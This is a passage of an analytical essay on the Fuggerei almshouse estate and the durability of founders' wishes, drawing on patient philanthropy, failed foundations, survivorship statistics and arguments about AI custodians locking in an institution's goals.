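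That is difficult to test, because the answer depends on how much we assume Jakob would have changed. If he kept his beliefs from 1521, he would probably ask first who was saying mass for him at St. Anna, and he might think 88 cents a silly rent. If he had grown up in modern Germany, he might not believe in purgatory, and he would know that the state already helps the poor with housing. He might then drop the prayers or spend the money on something else entirely. Depending on the assumptions, almost any policy could be attributed to him.

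Some evidence bears on whether Jakob would have wanted the elderly tenants. He knew of Egen's almshouse for infirm old men and built something very different, which suggests that he didn't want to run a home for the old. On the other hand, a pensioner who scrapes by and is too proud to ask for help is perhaps modern Augsburg's closest equivalent to the shamefaced poor. The answer depends on whether Jakob cared more that his tenants worked or that they did not beg. He mentioned both in 1516, but the rest of his design favours work, so the present mix of tenants is probably a departure from his wishes, though a humane one.

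Francesco Datini, the merchant of Prato, spared his administrators this guesswork by telling them to help the poor as an existing local charity did, "or better", and to follow their consciences. They used this freedom at once. Scheller reports that they gave away half of their grain as bread or flour in 1416–17 but only a tenth by 1427–28, because they had turned to selling grain and bread cheaply instead. Later they also contributed to dowries. These changes were consistent with Datini's instructions, since he had asked them to use their judgement. Jakob, by contrast, fixed the rent, the prayers and the kind of tenant, so his successors have had to justify their larger changes by appealing to his purpose.

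According to the Fugger Foundations' *Fuggerei NEXT500*, Jakob Fugger left his successors one open-ended instruction, to do whatever the estate needed to continue and, if possible, to "increase" it. The Foundations conclude from this, and from the words on the entrance tablets about setting an example, that the idea should spread. NEXT500, their programme for the 500th anniversary, invites people and institutions anywhere in the world to found a "Fuggerei of the future". The programme included a blueprint, the "Fugger Code", and five weeks of events in Augsburg in May and June 2022.

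The programme's reading of Jakob is a stretch, though not an absurd one. The duty to increase applied to his own estate, which the family has enlarged several times. The tablets support the hope that others would copy it, but Jakob wanted to inspire other rich citizens and left no money for a movement. The programme also did not settle who should pay for the new estates. Rollenhagen asks whether they would be funded by private fortunes, as the original is, or by public money.

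The Fugger Foundations describe the programme's idea at length but name no settlement built because of it. In Schiersner's account, the closest thing to a copy of the Fuggerei is still Susanne Neidhart's bequest of 1558.

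## What the Fuggerei can show about other institutions

People who want to shape the distant future have a practical reason to study how long a founder's wishes can last. Long-termism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, has inspired proposals for charitable funds that would run for centuries. Some long-termists also worry about lock-in, in which some values or arrangements become so stable that they persist for a very long time. The Fuggerei has kept its founder's rent for 500 years and looks like obvious evidence for both discussions, but none of the main texts seems to cite it.

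People who hold up the Fuggerei as a model are mostly interested in housing. Cansel Kiziltepe, a state secretary in the German housing ministry, visited in June 2022 and said it proved that affordable homes could also be good, according to a press release from the Fugger Foundations. She wanted similar estates elsewhere in Germany, perhaps in Berlin. MVRDV's *Fuggerei of the Future* describes a manual for new Fuggereien that the Dutch architects developed with the Foundations, including studies for Lithuania, Sierra Leone and a second site in Augsburg. Kiziltepe's conclusion needs a qualification. The Fuggerei's rents cover almost none of its cost, so it shows that good housing can be cheap for tenants if somebody else has already paid for it.

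### Patient philanthropy

The long-termist idea closest to Jakob's is patient philanthropy, investing money now to give much later. The economist Philip Trammell worked out much of the theory. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he considers a donor more patient than the other funders of the same cause. Such a donor often does best to give nothing until the fund is large, since the others are already spending. He concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

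Founders Pledge (2020), an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, proposed such a fund, which might keep donations invested for centuries or millennia. It expected the fund to gain from other investors' impatience and fear of risk, and from learning more about which projects work. It weighed these gains against the possibility that the present is an unusually influential time, and the danger that a state takes the money or later trustees misuse it. One commenter objected that safe investments typically earn between −1 and 2 per cent a year after inflation, so patience alone may earn little.

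Founders Pledge opened the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million after nearly two years of preparation. It looked to the Wellcome Trust, the Nobel Foundation, the Catholic Church and the waqfs (the permanent endowments of Islamic law), among others, as precedents, but didn't mention the Fuggerei. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* sets out a plan to develop the fund over ten years and eventually make it a separate charity.

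The Fuggerei is also an imperfect precedent for leaving money to compound, because Jakob's foundation was meant to spend its income. Suppose his heirs had housed nobody and reinvested all the income from the 10,000 gulden, earning 2 per cent a year above wage growth. After 500 years the fund would be worth about 200 million weekly wages, or €140 billion at €700 a week. The real foundations have to ask for donations to renovate flats. Their history shows that an endowment can fund the same service for centuries, but it is no evidence that money can be left to compound for that long.

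People who have tried this have had mixed results. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. By 1990 the two funds held about $5 million and $2.3 million, having earned roughly 2 per cent a year after inflation. The merchant Peter Thellusson left a fortune to accumulate for generations. According to *Let Us Give To Future*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, the dispute over his will took 62 years to resolve, legal fees consumed much of the money, and Parliament stopped anyone from trying it again. The essayist Gwern Branwen cites the estate of the American Wellington Burt in a comment on *A rational altruist punch in the stomach*, a post about Hanson's argument for very long investments. The estate lost about 75 per cent of its real value in almost a century, even though it met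 no great disaster.

There is also a moral objection to waiting. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people now, and recipients who invest it at 7 per cent a year. In a century they or their descendants would have about $8.7 trillion. If they would rather spend the money sooner, a donor who waits needs a good reason to overrule them. One possible reason is that people care too little about their distant descendants. Jakob's arrangement largely avoids the problem, because every generation of poor citizens gets some of the benefit.

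### Learning from the survivors

According to Florian Ulrich Jehn's summary, *Deep-time organizations*, by Frederic Hanusch and Frank Biermann, compares twelve bodies that are each among the oldest in their field, such as Sweden's central bank and the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in Paris, and finds twelve patterns of longevity. The Fuggerei fits several: it restricts membership, meets a basic human need and has stuck to its main task. It doesn't fit the advice to settle somewhere safe, since Augsburg suffered war damage in the Thirty Years' War and in 1944, and it doesn't involve the public much in its management.

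Jehn suspects that a different set of old organisations might yield different patterns. A bigger problem is that the set leaves out organisations that failed. Rose, in *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, reports that 90 per cent of companies over 200 years old have 300 employees or fewer. Most companies of any age are small, so this may not be evidence that small size helps a company survive. He also finds that 23 per cent of a sample of 1,000 companies over 300 years old are in the alcohol business, but this doesn't show that being in that business helps an institution last.

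A single survivor is more useful against people who think permanence is impossible, because one success is enough to refute the claim that a founder's terms can't last. Jakob's ceiling on rent and his three daily prayers are still in force. Branwen maintains that no institutional structure would let a charity accumulate wealth for centuries or millennia. *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association, points out that the perpetual trusts of the ancient world are all defunct. In its advice to donors, the association warns that there is "no firm legal barrier" to a foundation's mission drifting, however clearly the founder writes it down. All of this may be true of most foundations, even though the Fuggerei is an exception.

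Other founders could also copy much of what he did. They could settle tax and jurisdiction with the city before building, ask for a service that any new tenant can perform, share control among several family lines and tell their successors to do whatever the foundation needs to survive. Borgolte's work on medieval foundations gives some reason to think this would work elsewhere. He found that the obligations between a foundation's administrators and its beneficiaries often lasted for centuries because people kept updating the founder's will.

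However, Jakob's other projects had many of the same advantages. The burial chapel shared the Fuggerei's deed, city and family, but lost its friars within thirteen years. The syphilis house stood on the estate itself, but closed around 1630. In an essay for the Katholische Akademie in Bayern, Schiersner describes the emphasis on work and community ties as guiding principles of the time, so many forgotten foundations may have had those too. Copying the Fuggerei's design is a reasonable bet, but one successful estate can't show which parts of the design mattered.

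### How comparable institutions failed

A foundation can close because its money runs out, lose its property to the state, or carry on with a different purpose. A founder would probably consider each a failure, but they happen at different rates and require different precautions.

The English chantries are the clearest example of confiscation. A chantry was an endowment that paid a priest to say masses for the founder's soul, much as Jakob relied on the friars of St. Anna to say them for his. In 1547 an act of Parliament dissolved more than 2,000 chantries and similar chapels on the grounds that purgatory was a superstition. Many were still doing what their founders had asked. They also had wealthy patrons, a religious purpose and close ties to the authorities, all of which Hanusch and Biermann include among their patterns of longevity.

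Waqfs were also meant to be permanent, since Islamic law did not allow temporary ones. By one estimate, the Ottoman Empire had 20,000 of them at the end of the 18th century, with a combined income equal to a third of the government's. Very few survive, according to Branwen, and later governments banned or expropriated many. Deeds from Istanbul suggest that ordinary waqfs seldom helped the poor and served mainly to shelter family wealth and to pay for prayers, which Jakob also wanted.

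Closure rates vary greatly between kinds of institution. Branwen cites an estimate that 99 per cent of businesses and organisations close within a century. The German inflation of 1923 ruined foundations that had lent out their capital, though without a national register nobody can say exactly how many. Universities have lasted far longer. Rose counts about 40 that are more than 500 years old. If about 80 had been founded by 1500, which is a rough figure, half are still open, and the risk of closure has been a little over 0.1 per cent a year. However, few of those universities still serve their medieval founders' purposes.

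Change of purpose is the hardest failure to count, because somebody has to decide how much change is too much. The usual example is the Ford Foundation, which Edsel Ford set up in 1936 with $25,000. *The Betrayal of Founders*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts the foundation's later grant-making with his father Henry's distrust of professional charity. But a *New Yorker* article, quoted by a commenter under the Founders Pledge proposal, attributes the huge bequests the foundation later received to the family's wish to avoid inheritance tax and keep control of the car company. The Fords may not have cared very much what the foundation did, in which case they had few intentions for its later managers to betray. Jakob's terms are at least detailed enough to show where his successors departed from them.

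*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on how quickly donors should expect to lose control of their money, puts the combined risk of expropriation and changing values at about 0.5 per cent a year for long-lived institutions. This is a guess, based partly on how often nations cease to exist. The essay puts the risk that a developed country expropriates all its investors at under 0.05 per cent, which would make changing values much the larger danger. But that figure comes from modern stock markets, so it leaves out earlier seizures such as the English Crown's confiscation of chantry endowments in the 1540s. A commenter on the essay points out that many old institutions survived by completely changing their values, so survival rates understate how often values change.

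### What one survivor can prove

If a foundation's yearly risk of failure, h, stays the same, its chance of lasting 500 years is e^(−500h). The table shows this chance for each of these rates, along with the results for an illustrative group of 300 foundations that succeed or fail independently.

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance that one foundation lasts 500 years | Expected survivors out of 300 | Chance of at least one survivor |
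|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 182 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 2 | 87% |
| 2% | 0.005% | 0.01 | 1.4% |

If someone had picked out the Fuggerei in 1521, before knowing whether it would last, its survival would now be strong evidence that its annual risk of failure was low. A foundation is about 90 times as likely to last 500 years with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as with a risk of 1 per cent.

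But nobody chose the Fuggerei as a case to study in 1521. People write about it because it survived, and if it had failed they would be writing about another survivor. The relevant probability is therefore that at least one foundation in the group survives, which is almost 100 per cent at the lower risk and 87 per cent at the higher one. On this basis, the evidence favours the lower risk by only about 1.15 to 1, which is very weak.

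Still, even a survivor picked in this way can rule out very high death rates. If 99 per cent of foundations died every century, a foundation's chance of lasting five centuries would be one in ten billion, and a million independent foundations would have only one chance in 10,000 of leaving even one survivor. Branwen uses that death rate to calculate that a perpetual fund has practically no chance of lasting 12,000 years. He is probably right about the 12,000 years, but the Fuggerei is good evidence that his rate is too high for at least some charities.

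At an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, about 182 of the 300 should still exist, and at 1 per cent only two. A historian could therefore learn more about the risk by listing every foundation in Augsburg in 1521 and tracing what became of each than by studying the Fuggerei again. The historian would need to record closures, confiscations and changes of purpose separately. The Fuggerei itself might not count as a complete success if changes of purpose were judged strictly.

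The risks to an institution change over time. The chantries were fairly safe for generations, and then nearly all were abolished at once. Rose thinks the most dangerous time for anything built to last is one generation after its founding, when it is no longer new but not yet venerable. If he is right, the Fuggerei was in most danger under Jakob's nephew Anton and should be safer now. Branwen expects the danger to grow with wealth, since large fortunes attract predators. That would be much more of a problem for a fund that compounds for centuries than for an estate that spends its income on poor tenants.

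Uncertainty about the risk also makes long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 500 years is 31 per cent. If the risk were always the average of the two, 0.55 per cent, the chance would be only 6 per cent. Another commenter in the discussion with Branwen similarly reasons that most of the expected value of a very long investment comes from the possibility that the risk of loss is very low.

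The assumption that institutions fail independently is even shakier, and Trammell and Branwen disagree about how much this matters. Trammell imagines a region where a wave of expropriation has a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving each year. A billion-dollar waqf there has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had split it into a billion waqfs of one dollar each, a single wave would still have taken all of them, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the survival rate was below one in a billion. Branwen replies that real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, and that if they all failed, this is valid evidence about how durable waqfs are. Trammell's argument is stronger, because the end of 2,000 chantries under one act is mostly evidence about the Parliament that passed it.

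His point also applies to the Fuggerei, where it helps the admirers' case. If shared disasters decided everything, the 300 foundations would all survive or all fail. The chance of any survivor at a 1 per cent risk would then drop from 87 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and finding one would again favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. In Augsburg the risks were partly shared. Its foundations all went through the Reformation, the annexation of 1806 and the inflation of 1923, but with different outcomes, as Egen's almshouse shows.

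### Custodians who do not die

Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* reports that some donors have been reconsidering patient philanthropy, the practice of holding money to give later, because experts now expect advanced AI sooner. If AI could make the world's values permanent, money that arrives a century later might come too late to influence them.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how that could happen in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022. AGI here means AI that can do all relevant work at least as well as people. Human institutions drift partly because their custodians die and their successors want something else. An AI custodian need not age, and its operators could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct errors by comparing them. In cases the founders had not foreseen, the institution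 could consult a system that reasons as they did. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it.

The condition about power is essential because a faithful custodian can prevent drift but not confiscation. The chantry priests were still saying their masses when Parliament took the endowments. The Fuggerei never had the power to prevent confiscation either. It survived by coming to terms with whoever ruled Augsburg, while the city changed its religion and its form of government several times. Jakob's terms persisted within the estate, but they did not control what happened outside it.

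The record of Jakob's heirs lends some support to the argument about custodians. About sixteen generations of Fuggers have lived since 1521, and most of them knew his wishes only from documents and family tradition, yet they kept his rules on rent and prayer. Custodians who never had to be replaced could presumably follow such simple rules at least as well.

Lawyers are already discussing a modest version of the idea. McGuireWoods' *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025) describes an AI trustee trained on the wishes of the person who set up the trust, so that it would decide as that person would have. Lloyd Brown, a legal scholar at Swansea University, argues that AI should be confined to operational work, because a trustee's job depends on discretion and judgement. The history of the Fuggerei mostly supports Brown, although judgement also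 produced the Catholics-only rule. Managers used their own judgement when they moved the endowment into land in 1660 and when they opened the estate to pensioners living alone.

An AI trained on Jakob's papers would have had to make the same decisions, and a perfect memory of 1521 would not have settled them. Branwen argues that people with other aims can easily take over an institution with a loose charter, while one with a rigid charter may keep to its original aim and become useless. He compares this dilemma to the difficulty of specifying goals for a powerful AI. Preserving the founder's judgement instead of his rules is a partial answer, but somebody must still decide how much the preserved founder may learn, and in Jakob's case that choice alone could determine whether the prayers continue.
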